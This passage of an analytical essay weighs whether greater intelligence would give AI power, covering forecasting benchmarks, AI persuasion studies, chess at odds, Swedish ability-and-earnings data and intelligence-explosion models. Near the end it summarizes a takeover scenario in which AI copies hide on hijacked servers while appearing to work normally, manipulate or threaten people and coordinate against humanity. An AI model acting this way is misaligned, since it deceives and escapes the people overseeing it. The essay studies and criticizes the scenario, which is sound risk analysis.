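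Expert pinball players do something similar. They catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, which keeps it away from the disks. In the online discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter quotes a claim that experts can keep a ball in play for days. Another argues that speed can replace accurate prediction. Fast control systems hold the turbulent gas in a fusion reactor in place without predicting its motion far ahead. A robot with a high-speed camera can win at rock-paper-scissors by watching the other player's hand and reacting in time, without a theory of how people choose.

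A planner can also choose a plan that tolerates mistakes. If ten steps must all succeed and each has an 80% chance, the plan works about 11% of the time. If the planner can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the plan works about 66% of the time, even though the planner's forecasts are no better.

These replies show that strategy depends less on long forecasts than Barak and Edelman suggest, and that fast thinking has an advantage their argument leaves out. But steering requires up-to-date information and the means to make large enough corrections. Von Neumann was talking about the weather, and people still can't steer a hurricane. In politics or war, opponents also make corrections, and each time a secret plotter intervenes, they have another chance to notice.

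### AI against expert forecasters

Two series of tests compare AI systems with people who have excellent records at forecasting real events. One of them, ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, whose predictions have consistently been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. It measures accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

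The gap between the best language models and superforecasters narrowed quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The median forecast from members of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported a gap of 0.017, about a year's progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

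Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines the forecasts of several models and has another model review their reasoning. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events. On questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

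Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the newer AI systems answered different questions. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which the Forecasting Research Institute agrees becomes less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters add that many questions depend more on access to data than on judgment, and that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

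The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old human baseline. In each of its tournaments, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of leading bots against the professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

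| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

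Parity on Metaculus makes the similar result on ForecastBench more believable. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he now considers them close. He works with a company that builds forecasting AI, however. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, including first.

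In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) counts their predictions on forecasting and persuasion among those that events have falsified or soon will. These results do not yet falsify the forecasting prediction, because the best systems roughly match experts but do not clearly outperform them. But the prediction would fail if AI improved even modestly from here.

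The results also don't show whether Barak and Edelman are right about a ceiling. AI has caught up with the best human forecasters, but that would happen whether those forecasters were near the limit of what anyone can predict or far below it. If they are near the limit, AI's progress on these questions should soon stall. The tests also cover short periods. According to *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and the answers were known within about five months. Nobody has yet been able to compare modern AI and people on ten-year forecasts.

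### What a small forecasting lead is worth

Even a slight advantage over a rival could be valuable. Suppose a trader makes even-money bets of $100 and has a 52% chance of winning each one. The chance of being ahead is 52% after one bet, about 89% after a thousand and over 99.9% after ten thousand. The expected profit after a thousand bets is $4,000. This assumes that the bets are independent and that the other side keeps accepting them.

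No system on ForecastBench has yet shown this kind of lead over the market. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 11. For questions from prediction platforms, ForecastBench gave them the current market price, so a forecaster could match the market by copying it. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A market price combines what many traders know, so it is harder to beat than one expert.

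The arithmetic also partly supports Barak and Edelman. A small lead becomes nearly certain profit only over many separate decisions. Trading involves that many, but a decade-long strategy usually doesn't. A chief executive who makes one big bet on a new technology gains very little from having a 52% chance of being right instead of 50%. The lead would matter more if the strategy could be broken into many smaller decisions.

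### Larger models or better training?

Barak and Edelman were skeptical that intelligence would make an AI much better at manipulating people. They remark that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows that being smarter can help very little. AI Impacts also gives a reason to doubt that an AI could manipulate people by simulating their brains and testing messages on the simulation. Chaotic activity in networks of neurons can make their exact behavior unpredictable in less than a second, so even a perfect copy of a brain might soon diverge from the original.

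Experiments have since tested how well AI persuades people without any such simulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The study measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

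Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns were logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same further training, the gain per tenfold increase was similar, at 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained further in their own ways, size had no reliable effect.

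Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, at least matching an older version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest hardware can therefore get much of the persuasive ability of a leading company's model.

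Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling a story or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Giving models details such as the person's age, politics and reasons for their opinion made them only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. This makes the argument from chaos less reassuring about persuasion, because the chatbots changed people's minds with arguments that worked on many people and didn't need to predict how a particular brain would respond. Chaos may still rule out the precise, long-term control of one person that some writers fear.

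A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

### AI against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, AI systems and people argued by text for positions on ten British policy issues. The human persuaders included online workers, the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000.

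The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement on average, compared with a conversation about a different topic, and how much more AI changed it.

| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written instead. They then made more factual claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had at first opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans,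 depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's lead came from its speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI's replies as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At full speed, it wrote more than five times as many words per reply as the uncoached debaters and moved opinion about one and a half times as far. The returns to speed therefore diminished, but the AI was still fast enough to beat every group of experts. Its advantage might be much smaller in spoken conversation, because a listener can take in only so many words a minute.

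In the last experiment, AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did. This is stronger evidence than a change on a rating scale, because the donations were real.

These results count against a broad version of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, that AI would be little better than trained people at persuasion. Their own prediction was only about persuading people to act against their self-interest. Donating to a children's charity costs money, but many donors are glad to have done it. Talking a guard into opening a locked door would be a better test, and a dangerous AI might need to do something more like that than like winning a policy debate.

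The experiments also did not make the comparison that Barak and Edelman consider the right one, because the debaters had no AI help during their conversations. A debater who could send the AI's replies would presumably do about as well as the AI. It is still unknown whether the debater's own judgment would add anything, as a person's once did in chess.

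## From better performance to power

AI beat elite debaters at changing people's minds, but a lead of a few points on a rating scale doesn't by itself bring power. Such a lead could decide a close election but would make little difference where one side already had 80% of the vote. How much power a lead brings depends on what the contest decides and on what else each side has.

### How small advantages grow

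In some contests a tiny lead wins the whole prize, as when a sprinter takes the gold medal by a hundredth of a second. Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that business can be similar. Shipping companies keep only a few percent of their revenue as profit, so one that removed the last 1–2% of inefficiency from its planning would have a major advantage. If a company takes in $100 and spends $97, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises its profit from $3 to almost $4.50. It could also lower its prices and take customers from rivals that can't match them.

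Repetition can make a likely win nearly certain. Gwern's example is a match between the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, and Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. The gap in Elo ratings gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If no games are drawn, Carlsen wins 6% of them, and he needs at least three wins out of five to take the match. The chance of exactly three is 10 × 0.06³ × 0.94², or about 0.19%, and four or five wins add very little. Komodo therefore wins about 99.8% of five-game matches, compared with 94% of single games, with no change in either player's strength.

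Draws would change these figures. A score of 94% could come from 88 wins and 12 draws in every hundred games, in which case Komodo would never lose a match. A player with a smaller advantage needs much longer matches to win reliably. Someone who wins 55% of games wins only 59% of five-game matches and about 84% of 101-game matches.

An advantage compounds when each gain adds to the resources available for the next. Gwern notes that beating the stock market by 1% a year is worth a billionaire's fortune, which is true for someone who manages $100 billion. But a small edge compounds slowly. An investor who earns 8% a year would need about 250 years to become ten times as rich as one who started with the same amount and earned 7%. If two companies start at the same size, and one doubles every year while the other grows by 10%, the first will be ten times as large as the second in less than four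 years. Compounding leads to dominance within a few years only if the leader grows much faster than everyone else and keeps doing so.

Advantages can also multiply within one piece of work. Gwern describes scientific output as a product of factors such as motivation, intelligence and creativity. Someone who was 10% better on each of five such factors would produce 61% more.

### What holds an advantage back

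Suppose two people bet $1 at a time until one of them has all the money. The weaker player starts with $100 and the better player with much less. This table gives the better player's chance of ending up with everything.

| Chance of winning each bet | Starting with $1 | Starting with $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% |
| 52% | 8% | 55% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% |
| 60% | 33% | 98% |

A player with a 55% chance of winning each bet will probably take all the money if they start with $10, but will probably go broke if they start with $1, because a few unlucky bets end the game before skill can make a difference. Repetition favors the better side only if it can survive its early losses. An AI that people would shut down after one failed bid for power is in the same position as the player with $1.

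Rivals can copy an advantage or combine against whoever has it. A company with a better product leads only until others learn to make the same thing, so its lead is worth only what it can gain before then. And a side with 40% of the resources may lose to an alliance of two others with 30% each.

Rules can cancel an advantage. An ordinary laptop can run a chess program that no human can beat, but tournament organizers disqualify any player who consults such a program during a game. Laws can also increase an advantage. Gwern suggests that if self-driving cars react even slightly faster than people, the difference in safety could push human drivers out of the market and perhaps lead governments to ban human driving.

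Some goals also need other people's consent. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board of directors would trust an AI chief executive blindly, since people already disagree about how well human executives perform. AI's skill at persuasion makes consent easier to get, but AI often failed to persuade people even in the British experiments.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can be used to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Volunteers have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on a neural network, to play this way. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs them on his home computers, and by December 2025 they had played more than a million games online.

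The table gives some results against strong players. The match with the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) describes the matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of blitz (fast chess). The last two rows are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

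| Opponent | Program's missing piece | Time for each player | Points, program first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 15–3 |
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5–14.5 |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

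In Jerusalem, the program moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 people at once. People won only five of the 31 games at rook odds, and every winner had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another chess program. Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an extra rook makes the contest even for a player rated about 2400, and an extra knight does so for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

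*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) gives the latest results. The program started each game without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. With three minutes for each player, the program scored more than 86% over the first 300 games. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move. After several more days and hundreds more games, grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20–14. He was the only player to beat the program over a series at that speed.

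If Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish 13, rated 3547, these results imply that a knight makes up for roughly 950 rating points and a rook for 1,150. At the historical rate of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, a knight offsets about a 10,000-fold increase. This estimate is very rough, because it mixes human and program ratings and attributes to computing gains that came partly from better algorithms, but it suggests that a moderate advantage in resources can offset an enormous difference in computing.

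Better methods can improve play from a disadvantage without more hardware. The program improved greatly at knight odds after its developers trained a network for such games. It learned to keep positions complicated and avoid even trades. Kaufman explains that being behind nine to eight is better than being behind five to four, against any opponent.

More time also helps people against chess engines. Kaufman compares the rook-odds games in blitz and in Jerusalem, and estimates that people play about 600 rating points better in slow games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, with an extra knight, drew four games and lost six when he had three minutes plus two seconds a move. In his four other games, he won one and drew three. If this carries over to real conflicts, people would do much better against an AI when they could force it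 to wait for them.

In chess, some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. A player with only a king, for example, can't win. Outside chess, the side with more resources can also buy better tools, find allies or refuse to compete. But unlike a chess player, whose opponent can see the whole board, an AI might be able to hide its preparations until its opponents could no longer use their advantage.

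### Chief executives, politicians and doctors

Sweden has unusually good data on how intelligence relates to power among people, because for decades almost every young man there took a cognitive test for military service. Barak and Edelman reproduce average scores for several occupations, on a scale from 1 to 9, from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues.

| Men's occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousands of kronor |
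|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

Doctors scored higher than politicians and chief executives but mostly earned less. Barak and Edelman cite the table to support their view that intelligence helps less with long-term strategy than with technical work. But chief executives of larger companies score higher and earn more than those of smaller ones. Ability may well help people advance in management, even if many of the most able choose medicine instead.

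In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) examined nearly all the male chief executives of Swedish companies. The median chief executive of a large company ranked in the top 5% of the population on a combination of three traits measured at age 18: cognitive ability, noncognitive ability (aspects of personality that matter at work) and height. Chief executives differed most from other skilled professionals in noncognitive ability. Pay rose steadily with the traits, but the correlation was fairly low. The researchers concluded that the traits seemed necessary but not sufficient for becoming a chief executive.

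Very few men in the top 5% ever run a large company. In an earlier version of the study, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2014) reported that these executives were in the top 0.2% for pay, and that the traits explained less than a quarter of the difference between chief executives' pay and everyone else's. Preferences may account for some of the rest. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of the most able people don't think the salary is worth the pressure and uncertainty.

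### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

If cognitive ability plateaus among the highest earners, that would suggest that intelligence stops bringing greater success beyond some level. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared test scores and wages for 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in status among prestigious occupations were unrelated to ability.

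Similar military data from Finland and Norway show no plateau. *IQ matters more at the very top* (Cowen, 2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country, in which average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) reports a preliminary analysis of the Finnish data, in which the curves for Finland and Sweden looked very similar below the top tenth of earners.

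Terviö couldn't explain the difference. Some future high earners in Sweden may have made little effort on the test, or business owners there may have taken more of their income in forms that don't count as earnings. The Swedish test is also too coarse to distinguish a very able person from an exceptional one, since about 15% of the men scored 8 or 9, according to figures quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2023). This probably didn't create the plateau, because a much finer scale made little difference to the curve in Finland.

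The studies disagree about the slope at the top, but both found that top earners were only moderately above average in ability. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings. This modest gap doesn't show that ability matters little. If ability and earnings both followed a bell curve on some suitable scale, with a correlation of 0.4, expected earnings on that scale would rise in a straight line with ability. The top 1% of earners would still average only 1.07 standard deviations above the mean in ability.

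This is because people of exceptional ability are rare. Suppose 1,000 able people each have a 5% chance of reaching the top and ten brilliant people each have a 50% chance. On average, 50 able people and five brilliant ones succeed. Only one in 11 of the successful people is brilliant, even though brilliance makes success ten times as likely.

Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu that can even produce the slight fall in ability at the very top. In the model, each success makes the next one more likely, so luck, rather than ability, compounds. A lucky start greatly helps people of moderate ability but makes little difference to the most able, who would have succeeded anyway. The most successful group can therefore be less able on average than the group below it.

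A better way to find out what ability brings is to measure it first and then look at how people do later. Terviö found that average earnings in Finland rose with test scores across the whole range, and slightly faster near the top. He cites another study in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Gwern cites long-term studies of gifted young people that also find no score above which achievement stops rising.

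### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from minds that are very alike. Gwern points out that people can repeat between about three and seven digits backward, and that the differences between more and less intelligent people barely show up on brain scans. Yet these small differences help determine who gets rich and who does leading scientific research. Gwern infers that a small improvement in ability can have large consequences.

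Competition could also explain part of this. If a university admits the best 1,000 applicants, a tiny difference in ability separates the last person it accepts from the first it rejects. Their lives may go very differently, even if both would have done equally good work. Human incomes therefore partly reflect the value of ranking above other people. An AI might gain little from being a hundred times better than the runner-up if being 1% better is already enough to win. Inventions are better evidence that greater ability itself produces more, because one person's invention doesn't usually stop others from inventing something else.

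Noise and selection can hide the benefits of ability. If some people don't try hard on a test, the correlation between ability and success will look weaker than it is. If the most able people avoid management, we can learn little from chief executives' scores about how well the most able would do in the job. An AI whose goals required power would not be deterred by the stress of the job.

No human study includes anyone with ten times the usual working memory or a hundred times the usual speed. A curve that is still rising at the top of the human range could continue, level off or get steeper just beyond it. The human data make it hard to believe that returns to intelligence reach zero among the most able people, but they don't show how far the returns continue. They also show that success takes more than intelligence. The University of Amsterdam (2023) quotes a researcher on the plateau study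 as saying that luck and the social environment a person is born into probably play a major role at the top. An AI starts without a family, a legal identity or a career, unless people give it substitutes for them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The comparison with other animals covers a much wider range of minds. Gwern lists about 250,000 neurons in a fly, 71 million in a mouse, 760 million in a cat and 86 billion in a person. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as good at catching mice. Gwern concludes that each added neuron probably brought less than the one before, and that people may not be that much smarter than other animals on an absolute scale. Even so, people have remade the planet and driven many other species to extinction, so on this reading diminishing returns in ability still led to enormous returns in power.

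Neuron count can't be the whole explanation, since elephants have 267 billion neurons, about three times as many as people. Gwern notes that elephants' large bodies take up many of these neurons, but that their intelligence is still striking.

Barak and Edelman give more credit to culture. They say people's much greater ability to pass on knowledge is arguably more important than the difference in intelligence between an individual person and an individual chimpanzee. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more discoveries, not because he was smarter. They estimate that the scientific revolution made the economy 10,000 times larger, even though people's brains were no larger than those of hunter-gatherers. If a small difference in brains were enough to bring great power, our ancestors should have gained it much sooner.

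The two readings are partly compatible. Chimpanzees can't join human culture just by living near people, so some difference in the brain had to make language possible before knowledge could build up. Barak and Edelman compare this to a threshold of complexity in computing, above which a system can in principle carry out any computation and its resources matter more than the complexity of its parts. They doubt that AI will cross another threshold that makes it as superior to people as people are to other animals.

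A modest improvement on the human mind might bring another large jump in power if human power comes from our brains. If it comes from culture instead, a single brilliant AI should worry us less, but large numbers of ordinary ones might worry us more. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written. Once one copy has learned something, a developer can transfer it exactly to all the others, while every human child has to learn it anew. An AI population could therefore be better than people at passing on knowledge, which, on Barak and Edelman's account, is what made people powerful.

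People also have important advantages that chimpanzees lacked. Chimpanzees couldn't read human books or use human inventions, but people can use much of what AI systems discover. The AI's culture therefore adds to human culture too, as long as people can understand and use the results. People also design the AI systems and own the computers they run on, while chimpanzees had no such control over early humans.

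### Whether numbers could be enough

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that an AI population might not need superhuman insight to overpower people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes that the AI systems have roughly human abilities and cooperate against humanity, and leaves why they would want to do this to other essays.

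He starts from a report in which Ajeya Cotra estimates that training the first AI able to do a remote worker's job would take far more computing than running it. When training ends, the developer could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more machines, which might bring their number into the billions.

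People could switch off the servers, so the copies would need somewhere safe to run. Karnofsky suggests they could rent property through people they had paid, deceived or threatened, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could recruit more allies, build robots and develop weapons. Once the copies could do enough damage, governments might hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today.

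The estimate of several hundred million copies is uncertain because it assumes that running each copy takes little computing power, and reasoning models can use far more on a hard question than older models did. If each copy needed a hundred times as much as Karnofsky assumes, there would be several million copies. That would still be a larger workforce than almost any company has, but it would no longer be comparable in size to humanity.

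A large population isn't powerful unless its members can act together. With a parallelization exponent of 0.3, 300 million copies working on one project would achieve only about as much as 350 independent workers. Large human organizations lose output in the same way. The loss would be much smaller for separate jobs, such as trading or breaking into different computers. Coordinating a secret revolt would be harder than formalizing a proof, because the copies couldn't openly share a database of tasks and one copy's failure could expose the others.

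The copies would also start with fewer resources than their opponents. The chess program makes up for a missing rook with far greater skill, but Karnofsky assumes that the copies have only human skill. They would have to gain resources before any open conflict, and for much of that time they would depend on people for electricity, replacement chips and legal ownership of their property.

Barak and Edelman would add that people would have AI systems on their side. Karnofsky considers a similar objection, that competing companies and governments with their own AI would keep one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems share goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate with one another, since the outcome then depends on the total strength of AI compared with people. Whether he is right depends largely on how independent the systems are. Copies of one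 model might all join the same revolt, for the same reason that they make the same mistakes. Systems from different developers could have conflicting goals, and some might do better by reporting a plot than by joining it.

Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. But governments put down many revolts, and an early failure by a few AI systems would give people a reason to restrict all the others.

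Whether people would do so depends on how much they relied on AI by then. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and to involve them in important business decisions and perhaps let them control robots and military drones. In that case, people would already have given the copies many of the resources they would otherwise have to acquire, and switching the systems off would shut down much of the economy.

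## What diminishing returns imply for AI that improves AI

An AI that does good AI research produces a better AI to do the next round of research, whereas a chess program doesn't get a faster computer by winning games. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives a small early example. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, found improvements that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%. Each such improvement may be harder to find than the one before, but the AI looking for it has also become more capable. Even with diminishing returns, the pace of self-improvement therefore depends on whether the AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

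### Naam's less capable successor

Naam applied his argument about chemistry to the design of minds. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him as writing that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that this can't be literally true, because the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent with almost no effort.

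The figure also conflicts with the start of Naam's story, in which a team with an intelligence of 1 built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If that AI has twice the team's ability and the same amount of time, it should manage a design twice as difficult as the team's. Under the square rule, the new AI would be 1.41 times as intelligent as its designer, not 0.7 times.

Naam's follow-up post uses a more sensible version, in which an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2. The table shows what happens if each AI has the same amount of time and computing power and designs its successor from scratch.

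| Designer | Difficulty in proportion to intelligence | Difficulty grows with the square | Difficulty grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 4 | 2.83 | 2.52 |
| Third AI | 8 | 3.36 | 2.72 |
| Fourth AI | 16 | 3.67 | 2.79 |
| Limit | None | 4 | 2.83 |

Naam concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than proportionally prevents a runaway. But the limits in the last row come from giving every AI the same resources and making it start from scratch. Gwern objects to the fixed resources because a capable AI could get more computers. Starting from scratch is just as unrealistic, because researchers build on earlier work.

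If each AI adds to its predecessors' work, the square rule no longer limits how intelligent AI can become. Reaching an intelligence of 2 takes 4 units of work in total, reaching 4 takes 16, and reaching 8 takes 64. Each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, but the AI doing the work is twice as capable, so the doubling takes only twice as long. Intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, so Naam is right that this isn't an explosion.

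Gwern adds that an intelligence explosion would still matter if it stopped well above the human level. Even in Naam's square-rule case, the final AI is four times as intelligent as the entire team that started the process.

Nobody has measured how fast the difficulty of designing a mind grows. Naam assumed that it grows as the square, by analogy with the fastest methods in chemistry. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, disagreed with him but compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several poorly known quantities. That comparison was fair in 2014, but researchers have since tried to measure some of the unknown quantities in the AI debate.

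### Felten's inference from chess

The computer scientist Ed Felten based a different argument on computer chess, writing on the blog of CITP, a technology policy center at Princeton University. Computer chess ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing AI is like playing chess, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear growth in its skill at designing AI.

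Felten turned this into an equation in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Over a time *T*, intelligence then grows roughly as *T* × log *T*, barely faster than linear growth. Between year 10 and year 100, it would grow 20-fold, compared with tenfold under linear growth.

The result depends heavily on the Elo scale. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord points out that chess programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning instead of by Elo rating. Those odds rose roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.6. If AI design followed this curve, intelligence would grow in proportion to time raised to the power of about 2.5, increasing about 300-fold between year 10 and year 100.

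Neither curve shows an explosion, so Felten's main conclusion still holds after the change of scale, although his estimate of the speed doesn't. His comparison of chess with AI design is the weaker part of the argument, because chess ratings measure how well programs play, and those programs had no part in designing their successors. Felten found it very plausible that AI design has similar returns, but he acknowledged that nobody could be sure. He argued that people who predict an explosion have to explain why AI design would be different.

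### Evidence from evolution and from past research

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked what returns an AI would get from cognitive reinvestment, or using improved thinking to improve thinking further. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as getting from the earlier, smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though natural selection didn't become more intelligent as brains improved. If a process that never improved could keep producing better brains at a fairly steady pace, a process that did improve might speed up.

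This is some evidence against very steep diminishing returns up to the human level. It is much weaker evidence about returns above that level, because early human ancestors may have had a lot of room for improvement. It also compares brains by what their owners achieved, much of which came from culture.

*New report*, an outline of Yudkowsky's paper, adds that Good set the starting point too high. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, but a much less capable one might also be enough. An AI that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else could still improve its successor.

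In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that claims of sustained rapid growth need strong evidence because rapid growth usually ends. In 1960, for example, a well-known model of population growth predicted an infinite human population by 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it will then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent.

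Thorstad argues in part that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad says this happens because researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and argues that using AI researchers instead of people therefore wouldn't prevent it.

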